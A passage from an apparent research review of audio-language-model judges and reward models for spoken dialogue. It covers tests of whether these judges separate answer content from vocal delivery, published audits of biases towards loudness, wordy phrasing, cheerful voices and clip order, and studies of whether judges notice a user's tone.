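A judge meant to score only content can correlate better with listeners' overall scores if it also scores delivery. Suppose content and delivery vary independently and by equal amounts across replies, and listeners' overall score is the sum of the two. A judge that measured content perfectly and ignored the voice would have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, with the overall score. A judge that weighted content and delivery equally, as the listeners do, would have a correlation of 1. In this setting, a content judge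 can exceed 0.71 only if delivery affects its score.

Chandra and colleagues compared each aspect score with human ratings of the same aspect. This is better, but their annotators heard the voice while judging the content, so delivery could still have influenced the content ratings. The labels used to train SageLM on content are less prone to this problem because they came from text.

### Ranking systems and judging single replies

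The AudioJudge ensemble's correlation of 0.91 also comes from averages over many replies, which can hide a high rate of wrong verdicts. Suppose that people prefer system A's reply to system B's on 80% of prompts, and that a judge gives the wrong verdict 35% of the time, at random. The judge will prefer A's reply on 59% of prompts:

$$0.80 \times 0.65 + 0.20 \times 0.35 = 0.59$$

That is enough to put A ahead of B about 95% of the time over SpeakBench's 82 prompts. This judge is adequate for a leaderboard, but it would mislabel more than a third of the preference pairs if it were used to label them for training.

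Manakul and colleagues compared GPT-4o-Audio's judgments with human ones on the written answers that they turned into speech. The model's ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.973 with the human ranking, but its verdict on a single pair matched the human verdict only 55.6% of the time. Guessing among a win for either reply and a tie would match 33% of the time. The three Gemini models in the test showed a similar gap between ranking systems and judging single pairs.

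The systems in SpeakBench were also easy to tell apart. In human comparisons, the best won about 80% of the time and the worst about 12%. Even so, the ensemble ranked one system third when people had ranked it seventh. With only 13 systems, small differences between judges mean little. Using three judges instead of one raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation from 0.846 to 0.912, but adding worked examples to the three prompts lowered it to 0.857.

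Averaging over prompts removes random errors but not a bias that always favours the same system. If one system always has the warmest voice, a judge that overrates warmth will overrate that system however many prompts the developer adds. The judges' known biases towards longer replies and certain positions in the presentation order raise similar concerns.

### When the better answer has the worse voice

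The most direct test of whether a reward separates delivery from content uses pairs in which one reply has better content and the other has better delivery. ChatReward-30K comes closest to providing such pairs. In one example, a user asks in English what to bear in mind when giving gifts in Britain, and requests an answer in English. A reply that gives sensible advice in Chinese receives a 3, while a reply in English about a pet turtle that has learned to dance salsa receives a 1. The scores correctly rank useful content above the requested delivery.

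But a judge can reject the turtle reply without knowing anything about Britain. Ji and colleagues told GPT-4 to make its bad replies both irrelevant and incorrect, so WavReward had little chance to learn about answers that are relevant and fluent but false, such as the warm answer about warfarin.

Some of SageLM's examples must also set content against delivery. For one group, Ge and colleagues randomly picked two different answers to the same question and assigned the right or wrong voice independently of answer quality, so the better answer will sometimes have had the wrong voice. They report no separate results for those pairs. The human labels behind TRACE could also be used to study such conflicts, since anyone can pick out the pairs in which one reply won on content and the other on paralinguistics. Chandra and colleagues instead set the content verdict to a tie in their calculations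 and counted how often another aspect then decided the result. This measures how much the combination rule uses delivery, but not whether delivery had already influenced the content verdict.

A developer could test whether a reward model separates delivery from content by using four recordings per question: a correct answer and a believable false one, each in a flat voice and a warm one. The content score should be the same for both recordings of an answer. The combined score should be higher for the correct answer in the flat voice than for the false answer in the warm voice, but it should still reward the warm voice where warmth suits the question. None of the papers on AudioJudge, TRACE, SageLM, WavReward, SDiaReward or GSRM reports such a test.

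## Testing whether audio judges favour louder or livelier speech

Published audits of audio judges are simpler than a test with four recordings per question. An auditor makes two clips that differ, as far as possible, in only one property and asks the judge to choose between them. A consistent preference must come from that property. The auditor presents each pair in both orders and asks human listeners the same question. Huo and colleagues published the fullest audit of this kind in September 2026.

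The tests covered six judges. Four were specialised speech judges built on the audio model Qwen2.5-Omni: SpeechJudge-BTRM, SpeechJudge-GRM, SQ-LLM and UniSRM. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were general-purpose models given written instructions. SpeechJudge-BTRM can only score single clips, so the pairwise tests used the other five judges. A win for the altered clip counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so an average of 0.5 means no overall preference. Fifteen listeners also gave 449 judgments on 60 pairs, choosing the clip with better "overall naturalness and speech quality".

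| Comparison | Judges, average | Judges, range | Listeners, average | Listeners, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder vs original | 0.578 | 0.541–0.616 | 0.612 | 0.548–0.671 |
| Richer vs concise wording | 0.707 | 0.570–0.846 | 0.547 | 0.464–0.627 |
| Happy vs neutral voice | 0.531 | 0.470–0.598 | 0.407 | 0.326–0.488 |
| Sad vs neutral voice | 0.403 | 0.328–0.555 | 0.217 | 0.129–0.320 |

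The judges' averages cover 80 to 200 pairs per comparison, but the listeners heard only 12 to 18, so small differences between the judges' and listeners' results mean little.

### Louder copies of the same clip

For the loudness test, the researchers generated 20 spoken sentences with each of four text-to-speech programs. They set all 80 clips to the same loudness, then made copies that were 3 or 6 decibels louder or quieter. Raising a clip by 6 decibels doubles the amplitude of its waveform and changes nothing else.

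All five pairwise judges favoured the copy that was 6 decibels louder. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the strongest preference, at 0.616, and was the only judge with a statistically significant preference for the copy that was 3 decibels louder. Both Gemini models also marked down the copy that was 6 decibels quieter, while the other three judges showed no clear reaction.

This bias is small. If 0.578 is treated as a win rate, the extra loudness added about 0.31 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, compared with 2 points for the correct answer in the two-drug example. The bias could still decide close comparisons, and it could harm training because a dialogue model could gain those points on every reply by raising its volume.

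The original clips were fairly quiet, 7 decibels below the level the researchers chose for their emotional recordings. The judges may therefore have preferred a comfortable volume, and the test doesn't show whether they would keep rewarding speech louder than that.

### Richer wording

The wording test used 149 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. Each pair contained an original Wikipedia sentence and a simplified version, such as "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide". Both were generated as speech by the same program in the same voice. Judges chose the richer original 70.7% of the time, while listeners had no clear preference.

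Richer sentences also take longer to say, so Huo and colleagues made two longer versions of each concise clip. One added silence to match the length of the richer clip, and the other repeated the concise speech. Neither addition helped, as the padded version scored 0.41 on average against the original concise clip and the repeated version scored 0.46. The richer clip still beat the padded one, scoring 0.70, so duration alone does not explain the preference.

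The averages hide large differences between judges. UniSRM almost always rejected the padded clip (0.082), while the other four judges averaged 0.49. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for the richer clip fell from 0.664 to 0.544 when the concise clip was padded, so duration may have affected that judge's choices, even though padding alone did not make the concise clip win. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro not to let length influence its verdict barely changed its preference, from 0.701 to 0.695.

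These judges were meant to assess how speech sounds, but of the four changes in the table, wording affected their verdicts most. A developer who used one of them for a delivery score would partly be rewarding wordier replies. Separating delivery from content therefore requires keeping wording out of the delivery score as well as keeping the voice out of the content score.

Manakul and colleagues found a related bias towards longer answers in judges comparing content. They took pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as ties and in which one transcript was at least five tokens longer. Every audio model they tested chose the longer answer more often. Such ties made up only about a fifth of their data, so the bias had little effect on how systems ranked. It would do more harm in preference pairs built from several similar answers by one model.

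### Happy, sad and neutral voices

The emotion test used recordings of ten people, each saying the same 20 sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices. The researchers equalised the loudness, trimmed the silence at both ends, and compared each emotional recording with the neutral one by the same speaker.

Four of the five judges preferred neutral voices to sad ones, and the listeners' preference was even stronger. UniSRM, SQ-LLM and Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred happy voices to neutral ones, while the other two judges had no clear preference. Listeners leaned towards the neutral recordings, but this preference was not statistically significant in one of the two checks. Angry voices scored 0.46 on average with the judges, and the listeners did not hear any angry recordings.

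The sentences had no surrounding conversation, so the test measured the average effect of each emotion ($D$ in the earlier notation), not whether the emotion suited the situation ($I$). If a developer used the judges' or listeners' verdicts as a reward, training would push a model away from a sombre voice even where it was appropriate.

### Biases that listeners share and biases that they don't

Listeners favoured the louder copy at least as much as the judges did, which shows that people notice the difference but doesn't make loudness evidence of quality. Both copies contain the same performance of the same words, and a user can turn up the volume. A consistent preference for a cue that cannot be relevant to the question is an error, however many people share it. Wording and emotion can reasonably affect how good speech sounds, so human preferences are a useful guide to when a judge gives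 them too much weight.

A judge's average can also differ from listeners' when their tastes are the same. If some of the judge's verdicts are random, its average will fall between 0.5 and the listeners' average. The results for loudness and sad voices fit this pattern. If the judge is more consistent than individual listeners, its average will be on the same side of 0.5 as theirs but further from it. This may be why Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a larger margin than people did in *TontaubeV1* (2026), a text-to-speech developer's report on its own system. The judge gave the system's prosody a score of 82.1% against a competitor's, while listeners preferred the system in 70.25% of comparisons.

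Neither explanation can account for the judges' average being on the opposite side of 0.5 from the listeners'. The result for happy delivery is therefore the clearest sign of a preference that only the judges have, although the human average rests on just 112 judgments of 15 pairs.

Both judges and listeners favoured richer wording, with averages above 0.5, but the judges gave it more weight relative to loudness. On the Bradley-Terry scale, richer wording was worth about 0.88 points to the judges and 0.19 to the listeners, while the extra 6 decibels were worth 0.31 and 0.46. The judges therefore gave wording nearly three times as much weight as loudness, and the listeners gave it less than half as much. Greater consistency alone would not explain this difference, because it would have made both of the judges' figures larger than the listeners'. The figures are rough because they count each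 tie as half a win, but they support the conclusion that judges overweight rich wording.

A developer can use human votes to expose and correct a preference that only audio judges have. When human listeners share the preference, more votes will reproduce it, so the developer has to remove the cue before anyone hears the clips.

### Presentation order and missing ties

The order of the two clips affected some judges far more than any acoustic change did. In the wording test, SpeechJudge-GRM chose the second clip in 91.6% of the comparisons where it picked a winner. With the emotional recordings, reversing the order changed the average preference by 0.10 for SQ-LLM, 0.68 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.80 for UniSRM. For example, if happy voices averaged 0.56 across both orders, a gap of 0.68 would mean they scored 0.90 in one order and 0.22 in the other.

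Averaging the two orders cancels this effect over many pairs, so the results in the table are still informative, but it doesn't make the verdict on an individual pair reliable. If a judge picks the second clip in both orders, it has given no usable preference, and a developer who collects only one order won't know that.

The order of the clips matters more when the comparison is difficult. Manakul and colleagues found that GPT-4o-Audio gave the same verdict on the content of spoken answers in both orders 89.8% of the time. When they asked it which of two clips was faster, it chose the second clip in both orders 49.2% of the time. When it rated synthetic speech, its position bias grew as the difference in quality shrank.

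Judges also declare too few ties. *ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa et al., 2026) included pairs in which both clips had the requested speaking style or neither did, so the right answer was a tie. People recognised these ties 85.3% of the time, compared with 18.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.8% for GPT-4o Audio. When a judge picks a winner between equally matched clips, an irrelevant cue, such as the order of the clips, can determine its choice. One version of SpeechJudge in the same study was 29.4 percentage points more accurate when the right answer came second than when it came first.

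### Single-clip scores and written explanations

Much of the preference for loudness disappeared when judges scored one clip at a time. SQ-LLM gave the original and the louder copies identical scores, although it had favoured the louder copy at 0.591 in pairwise comparisons. UniSRM's scores rose by only 0.09 on a five-point scale, and neither Gemini model's scores changed significantly. SpeechJudge-BTRM gave quieter copies lower scores but did not give louder ones higher scores.

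This is partly because the scales are coarse, so a slight preference rarely turns a 4 into a 5. When Huo and colleagues added a second of silence to both ends of each clip, UniSRM gave 86% of the clips the same score. When it judged clips in pairs, it chose the padded clip only 6.9% of the time. They conclude that pairwise judging makes acoustic shortcuts easier to see but also gives them more influence over the result.

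In at least one exception, added silence raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for single clips by about half a point on a ten-point scale but made no difference to its choices between pairs. An audit should therefore include whichever kind of judging the developer plans to use.

Reading a judge's explanations cannot replace an audit. In the loudness test, UniSRM's explanations never used words such as "loud" or "quiet", and fewer than 1% mentioned amplitude or level, but all of them used general terms such as "prosody" and "naturalness". In the wording test, at most 3% of the explanations from three judges mentioned length. Explanations mentioned repetition more often, at rates from 5.7% to 27.9% across four judges.

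In one comparison, SpeechJudge-GRM gave a neutral recording a 9 and a sad recording of the same sentence a 2. It described the sad one as slow, flat and "robotic", although the same person recorded both. The judge detected real differences in pace and pitch but treated them as faults in synthetic speech instead of signs of sadness.

Counting words is a limited method, because "prosody" can refer to several cues and a judge may respond to something it never names. Still, a developer who relied on these explanations would almost certainly have missed the preference for loudness.

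### Removing the words and keeping the prosody

Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, did the reverse, destroying the words and preserving the prosody. They had audio models score the safety of spoken dialogues from 0 to 1. Some dialogues contained one turn with harmful content, such as a threat or harassment, at one of five levels of severity. To measure a judge's sensitivity, they compared its average score for safe dialogues with its average at each level and took the smallest drop. They also measured how often it put the levels in the right order.

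The researchers estimated the effect of prosody on both measures while holding the text fixed. A text-only model served as a control because it has no access to prosody, so its effect must be zero. They then repeated the measurement with 160-millisecond stretches of the audio reversed, which makes the words unintelligible but keeps the overall duration and the rise and fall in energy.

Prosody shifted MERaLiON-2's sensitivity by 0.055 with normal audio and by 0.088 with scrambled words. It shifted Qwen2-Audio's ordering of severity by 0.087 with normal audio and by 0.076 with scrambled words. Audio Flamingo 3's sensitivity stayed about the same in both conditions. The effects that remained after scrambling cannot depend on recognising the words, so at least some of these judges were responding to the sound itself.

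That isn't necessarily a mistake in a safety judge, because tone can turn an innocent sentence into a threat. The same method would be a stricter test of a content score, because making the words unintelligible removes the advice about warfarin. A warm and a flat recording should then receive the same score for accuracy.

Ivry and Watanabe also replaced single turns in safe dialogues with synthetic speech that had the same words and imitated the original voice and emotion. Safety scores rose by 0.014 to 0.031 for all three audio models tested. The change is small, but it is a reason to put both replies through the synthesiser when using neutral-voice resynthesis with an audio judge, even if one already sounds neutral.

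### Precautions for developers

Huo and colleagues recommend matching loudness and trimming silence from both ends of each clip before judging, unless either is part of what the judge should assess. They also recommend presenting pairs in both orders, reporting single-clip scores beside pairwise results where possible, and checking with listeners when a cue might legitimately affect quality. Matching loudness and trimming silence remove those cues completely and take almost no effort, but they don't address a preference for happy voices or rich wording.

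The researchers advise people who train judges to use explanations that point to something audible at a particular place, such as a mispronounced word or a long pause. They have released their test materials as SpeechJudgeAudit so that others can audit new judges.

The audit found no consistent preference for male or female speakers, or for North American or British accents, and the Qwen-based judges did not favour speech from a Qwen text-to-speech program. All the recordings were in English and covered a limited set of voices, so these results do not show that the judges are fair to speakers in general.

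### Correct or wrong, warm or flat

The audit's main gap is that its judges assessed speech quality, not whether an answer was right. A judge that prefers a happy voice when asked about naturalness might ignore it when asked about drug interactions. Manakul and colleagues' noise test is somewhat encouraging. They added white noise to spoken answers until it was almost as strong as the speech, and 73% to 93% of GPT-4o-Audio's verdicts on content stayed the same, depending on the original verdict. But a judge is unlikely to mistake noise for quality, the way it might mistake warmth.

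The four-recording test described earlier, in which a correct and a wrong answer are each spoken in a flat and a warm voice, would settle this question. The two answers should be similar in length and style, because judges favour rich wording. Each set of four recordings should use one speaker at the same loudness, and the test should be repeated with several speakers.

Let $s_{+F}$ and $s_{+W}$ be the scores of the correct answer in the flat and warm voices, and $s_{-F}$ and $s_{-W}$ those of the wrong answer. The average value of being correct, $K$, and the average value of warmth, $V$, are

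$$K = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{+F} - s_{-F}) + (s_{+W} - s_{-W})\big], \qquad V = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{+W} - s_{+F}) + (s_{-W} - s_{-F})\big]$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$s_{+F} - s_{-W} = K - V$$

so the correct, flat answer wins whenever correctness is worth more than warmth. In the two-drug example, $K$ is 2 and $V$ is 2.5, so the warm, wrong answer wins.

With a pairwise judge, the tester can measure the effect of delivery by counting errors. Suppose the judge picks the wrong answer on 10% of 200 questions when both voices are flat, and on 25% when the wrong answer is spoken warmly. The warm delivery has then raised the error rate by 15 percentage points, plus or minus about seven. Asking the judge separately which answer is correct and which reply is better overall would show whether warmth affects its judgement of the facts or only its overall preference. Giving the same pairs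 to experts and to ordinary listeners would show which of the judge's errors people also make.

No published study appears to have run this test on an audio judge. Broukhim and colleagues came close by playing the same answers in several voices, but they did not pair correct answers with wrong ones. *An Experiment in Prosody and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction* used a similar design to study trust rather than correctness. People played a game with an AI partner that spoke with or without suitable prosody and with or without words.

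Other studies give reasons to expect an effect. Tam and Chen (2025), in *MedVoiceBias*, gave audio models 170 clinical cases in 36 voices that varied in age, gender and emotion. The models' recommendations for surgery differed by up to 35% from those they gave for the same cases in writing. The models were making decisions rather than judging answers, and some of the difference may come from hearing a case instead of reading it. Adding speech to a system's text also led people to rate its information as more accurate in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), an experiment with 2,165 participants. The four experiments in *Voice Persuades* (2019) found that speakers who modulated their voices to persuade could sway listeners' attitudes and choices, even when listeners noticed the attempt.

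The results also need updating, because nobody seems to have repeated the loudness, wording and emotion tests on newer models. The newest judge that Huo and colleagues audited was Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, and Manakul and colleagues tested GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini models up to 2.5 Flash for bias. Broukhim and colleagues have since used Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Omni Flash to rate spoken answers, but they compared the ratings with human ones and did not test whether the judges preferred loud or happy speech.

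## Testing whether audio judges notice tone when it matters

A judge that doesn't use sound can get a perfect result in an audit for unwanted preferences. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-Omni-Thinking compare two clips joined into one recording, and presented every pair in both orders. The model chose the same position both times, so each clip won exactly half of its comparisons. In an audit like the one by Huo and colleagues, that result would mean no preference for loud or happy speech. But this model also had no preference between a clean recording and one with noise as strong as the speech.

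The clinic's voice assistant, whose cheerful voice gains a point on good news and loses one on bad news, shows what is missing from such an audit. Let $s_{GC}$ and $s_{GN}$ be a judge's scores for good news in a cheerful and a neutral voice, and $s_{BC}$ and $s_{BN}$ its scores for bad news. The average value of cheerfulness, $V$, and the value of its fit with the news, $F$, are

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{GC} - s_{GN}) + (s_{BC} - s_{BN})\big], \qquad F = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{GC} - s_{GN}) - (s_{BC} - s_{BN})\big]$$

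A good judge has $V = 0$ and $F = 1$. A judge that ignores the voice also has $V = 0$, but its $F$ is 0. It gives every reading of a text the same delivery score, so training on that score cannot teach a model to use a sober tone when announcing a tumour.

A judge can also miss emotion because it treats most voices as neutral. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) reports this tendency in audio models, even for clips without words.

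### One sentence, two tones, two right replies

Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, tested whether a judge's choice of reply changes with the user's tone. Each item has two recordings of the same words in different tones and two replies, one suited to each tone. Suppose a user says, "They've moved the wedding to June." A good reply would acknowledge the disruption if she sounds angry, but express excitement if she sounds pleasantly surprised.

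For the single-turn items, the researchers took 189 emotionally ambiguous sentences and had a speech program read each one with two contrasting emotions, such as anger and sadness. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote replies that responded to each emotion without naming it. In the pairwise task, the judge hears one recording and chooses between the two replies. Suppose it picks a given reply with probability $q_1$ when the user's tone calls for that reply, and with probability $q_0$ when the tone calls for the other one. Each item appears once with each tone, so the judge's accuracy is

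$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[q_1 + (1 - q_0)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(q_1 - q_0)$$

A judge that ignores tone scores 50%, however strongly it prefers the wording of one reply. An accuracy of 65% means changing the tone shifted the judge's choices by 30 percentage points.

In the matching task, the judge hears both recordings and both replies and has to match each reply to its recording. Real users don't say everything twice in different tones, so the task only tests whether a judge can tell the tones apart when the contrast is obvious.

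The multi-turn items come from 500 pairs of conversations, with about ten turns each. The words are the same in both versions until the final reply, but the user's mood changes at different points. In one pair, the assistant fails to find a cheap seafood restaurant and later gives an unclear answer about the cleanliness of a guesthouse's bathrooms. The user sounds frazzled from the first failure on in one version, and only after the second in the other. The right final reply apologises for whichever failure upset her.

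The table shows accuracy when the prompt told the judge to focus on tone (single-turn) or on when and why the tone changed (multi-turn).

| Judge | Single-turn, pairwise | Single-turn, matching | Multi-turn, pairwise | Multi-turn, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 65.3% | 91.0% | 51.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 58.7% | 83.1% | 53.0% | 79.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 60.1% | 86.0% | 54.5% | 65.8% |
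| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 55.9% | 49.2% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 47.1% | 54.1% | 51.1% | 48.4% |
| People (median) | 63.0% | not tested | 90.0% | not tested |

Without the instruction to focus on tone, Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy on the single-turn pairwise task fell to 55.2%. A developer who asks only which reply is better will therefore get a judgment that hardly depends on how the user sounded.

All eleven judges scored between 48.3% and 54.5% on the multi-turn pairwise task, while every human listener scored at least 87.5%. The listeners could also read a transcript of the conversation, but three of the Gemini judges still scored below 56% when given transcripts. Asking judges to rate each reply separately did not help either. The judges had trouble working out when the mood had changed and what had caused it. Conversation length was not the main obstacle, because Gemini-3-Pro reached 77.6%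 on an earlier set of conversations in which the user's last turn was enough to identify the right reply.

### Why matching is easier than judging one case

Hearing two recordings gives a judge more evidence than hearing one, but that explains only a small part of the gap. A preference for one reply's wording could explain much of the rest, because it affects the pairwise task but cancels out in matching.

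A rough model shows how large that preference would have to be. Suppose the user's tone pushes the judge towards the right reply with strength $\mu$, the judge prefers the wording of one reply with strength $b$, and each recording adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the two accuracies are

$$\text{pairwise} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi(\mu + b) + \Phi(\mu - b)\big], \qquad \text{matching} = \Phi(\sqrt{2}\,\mu)$$

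Gemini-3-Pro's score of 91.0% in matching implies that $\mu$ is about 0.95. Its pairwise accuracy would then be 83% if it had no preference for either wording. The observed 65.3% requires $b$ to be about 1.4, which would make the preference for one wording about 1.5 times as strong as the effect of tone.

Miller and colleagues had another AI model rate the replies, and they conclude that differences in quality did not bias the judges. However, the two replies in a typical pair differed by a full point out of five on both relevance and naturalness, so the judges may still have favoured the better reply. Hearing the tones side by side may also make each one easier to recognise, which the model described earlier does not account for.

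### Perceiving the tone, choosing the reply, and doing both

Miller and colleagues added two probes to the pairwise task to find out whether a judge that gave a wrong verdict had misheard the tone or had recognised it but chosen the wrong reply for it. In the perception probe, the judge hears the user and picks the emotion from two options. In the mapping probe, it reads a transcript labelled with the correct emotion and chooses a reply. They also tried a two-step version, in which the judge first names the emotion and then chooses a reply from a transcript labelled with its own answer.

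| Judge and items | Perceives the tone | Chooses when told the tone | Does both at once | Does both in two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro, single-turn | 76.5% | 96.6% | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, single-turn | 82.0% | 94.3% | 60.1% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o, single-turn | 59.0% | 92.6% | 53.8% | 56.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, multi-turn | 88.9% per turn | 70.3% | 51.6% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o, multi-turn | 59.6% per turn | 52.3% | 49.2% | 49.3% |

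GPT-4o mostly failed to perceive the tone on single-turn items. The Gemini models often perceived it and knew which reply it called for, but still chose the other reply. The researchers call this a "Potemkin" failure, and Gemini-3-Pro made it on 26% of the items for which it had passed both probes. Lucky guesses probably inflate that figure. With two options, a judge could reach 76.5% accuracy by recognising 53% of the tones and guessing the rest, so nearly a third of its correct answers could be guesses. If it guessed again when choosing the reply on those items, luck alone would produce a failure rate of about 15%.

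The two-step results are better evidence that the Gemini models underuse what they hear. If Gemini-2.5-Pro always acted on the emotion it had named, right or wrong, its expected accuracy would be

$$0.820 \times 0.943 + 0.180 \times 0.057 = 0.78$$

which matches the observed 78.4%. The same calculation for Gemini-3-Pro gives 75%, and the observed figure is 74.3%. Writing the emotion down thus made these judges use it almost fully, and a developer can add that step with one extra request.

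Giving Gemini-3-Pro the correct emotion for every turn helps much less with the multi-turn items, where it still chose the right reply only 70% of the time. Without them, it also has to identify several emotions in a row. If errors are independent, a model with 88.9% accuracy per turn would identify the emotions in all five turns of a dialogue with five user turns only 56% of the time.

Research on voice assistants shows a similar gap between hearing tone and acting on it. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) gave two audio models tasks in which a user's hesitant tone was the only sign that a recommendation was unsatisfactory. Adding the recording to the transcript raised the success rate from 14.3% to 15.1%. Having the models first write down whether the user seemed satisfied raised it to 39.6%.

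Measurements of models' internal states suggest why. *Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, from the model family underlying the four specialised judges in the loudness audit. A simple classifier trained on the model's early internal states could tell which of two stretches of speech had the higher pitch 88.0% of the time. The model's own answers were right 54.3% of the time, little better than guessing. An earlier paper, *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026), showed that editing a model's internal states could push its answer towards the emotion or intonation in the recording, so the information can affect the output.

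Training can fix much of this. After Peng and colleagues trained part of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on roughly 104,000 questions about sound, its accuracy on patterns such as stress and intonation rose from 34.0% to 78.4%, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 75.4%. Its average accuracy on questions that the words alone can usually answer changed by less than a percentage point. The questions have definite answers, so the result doesn't show that the trained model would be a good judge of which tone suits a situation.

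The counterfactual audit tests only part of that ability. It varies the user's tone and the words of the reply, but not how the reply sounds. A judge could pass it and still give full marks to a sympathetic sentence read in a euphoric voice.

### What weak human results mean for the labels

Seven students scored between 54% and 72% on the single-turn items, and together they got 218 of 350 right (62%). One of the researchers, who had not built this set of items, got all 25 assigned items right. The median of 63% includes the researcher's score.

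The correct answers in this audit come from the instructions given to the speech program, not from listeners. If the instruction was to sound sad, the reply written for sadness is correct, even if no one can hear the sadness. Even small models usually chose the correct reply when given the emotion, so the replies seem clear enough, and the main difficulty is probably hearing the emotion. The students may also have differed in how well they caught subtle cues, particularly as some were not native English speakers.

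Gemini-3-Pro scored slightly higher than the students, so the single-turn results cannot show that the best judges are worse than ordinary listeners. A reward based on these labels could train a dialogue model to react to distinctions that most people would miss. A developer could avoid this by playing each recording to several listeners and keeping only the recordings they agree on. The gap between matching and pairwise judging is still informative because it compares each judge with itself, although nobody tested whether people also do much better at matching.

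The multi-turn labels are much more reliable, with five listeners scoring between 87.5% and 93.9%. The findings also don't seem to depend on synthetic speech. When Miller and colleagues replaced the synthetic single-turn recordings with human ones, each judge's pattern of successes and failures barely changed.

### Recognising a quality, and recognising its absence

ParaPairAudioBench tests whether judges can tell which of two clips better matches a requested style, speaking rate, emphasis, age or gender. This is a simpler task than judging whether a reply suits the user. Jeon and colleagues gave the judges 5,175 pairs. People were right 79.2% of the time on a sample of 250 pairs. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 61.5% of the time, and the five judges averaged about 32 points below people.

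For Gemini 2.5 Flash, most of the gap came from ties, where neither clip is the better match. The table averages results over the four qualities for which the benchmark includes ties.

| Pairs | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clip is better | 83.5% | 80.9% | 67.5% |
| Tie | 68.8% | 29.1% | 10.3% |

Gemini usually picked the clip that was closer to the request, but it rarely flagged cases where neither clip met it. When both clips failed, a developer using its verdicts would reward the less inappropriate voice. Scoring each clip against a minimum standard before comparing them might help, as it did for the human annotators who could label both replies bad.

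Differences in wording also interfered with Gemini's judgments of style. Gemini was right 83.8% of the time when both clips had the same words, but only 36.6% of the time when the words differed, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. People scored about 86% with the same words and 85% with different words. Two models' replies to a prompt almost always have different words, so a developer should not expect 83.8% accuracy in ordinary comparisons. That figure is more relevant to pairs made by recording several spoken versions of one text.

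The pattern reversed for emphasis. Gemini scored 43.5% with the same words and 56.4% with different ones, perhaps because the rhythm of a different sentence made the stressed word more noticeable. Same-word pairs therefore do not help with every kind of prosody.

### Written labels that override the recording

Giving a judge a written description of the sound, as TRACE does, is one way to get it to consider tone, but errors in the description could mislead it. Park and colleagues tested this risk by adding false information to the description. They asked six judges to identify which of eight emotions was expressed in each of 240 acted clips. From the audio alone, accuracy ranged from 13%, about chance, to 68%.

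When the judges received written descriptions of pitch, loudness and similar features in place of the audio, they scored between 13% and 19%. Adding the emotion predicted by a specialised classifier raised five of the six judges to 80%, the classifier's own accuracy. These judges improved by copying the label rather than by reasoning about the acoustic measurements. TRACE's descriptions also contain scores from an emotion classifier, so its judgements of tone may be only as accurate as that classifier, though Park and colleagues did not test TRACE itself.

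The researchers then gave the judges the audio and a description with a deliberately wrong emotion. Five of the six judges were right at most 10% of the time. Accuracy fell from 47% to 10% for Gemini-3-Flash and from 68% to 38% for Audio-Flamingo-3, the best at recognizing emotion.

Wrong labels did little harm when the judges could easily check them. In the same test with four languages instead of eight emotions, the four judges that could reliably identify the language by ear stayed at 97% or above. Emotion is much harder for these judges to verify, so wrong emotion labels can do more harm.

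A wrong emotion supplied as a reference answer had a similar effect, and the size of the effect depended on where the emotion appeared in the prompt. GPT-Audio repeated it 45% of the time when it came after the question and 99% of the time when it appeared as a hint in the scoring instructions. A judge choosing at random would repeat it 14% of the time. The second step of the two-step method is therefore likely to accept whatever emotion it receives, so anyone who uses the method should check the first step against human listeners.

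### A study in which a judge agreed with people

The most favourable evidence for audio judges comes from Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*. They gave four spoken dialogue models 20 sentences to say in specified ways, such as sobbing while the voice gradually fades. Four people and two AI judges rated the 80 recordings from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores correlated with each person's at 0.640 on average, compared with 0.596 between pairs of people. GPT-4o's scores correlated with people's at only 0.355.

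In a second task, the dialogue models acted out 20 scenes, and the raters judged whether the speaking style suited the situation. Gemini's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.319 and GPT-4o's at 0.305, compared with 0.253 between two people.

Matching the agreement between two people is a good result, but a judge could do better. If each person's score is a shared opinion plus independent error, a judge that captured the shared opinion perfectly would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.596} = 0.77$ with any one person on the first task and $\sqrt{0.253} = 0.50$ on the second. Gemini was roughly as useful as one extra listener after the researchers combined five of its answers for each recording, which removes some of its random error.

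Some of the agreement may also have come from the words. In the first task, a recording that did not follow the text got a 1, and some models read the word "sigh" aloud instead of sighing. In the second task, poor dialogue got a 2 no matter how well the models spoke it. The study did not include a judge that read only the transcripts, which would have shown how much of the agreement depended on sound.

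### Why the results differ

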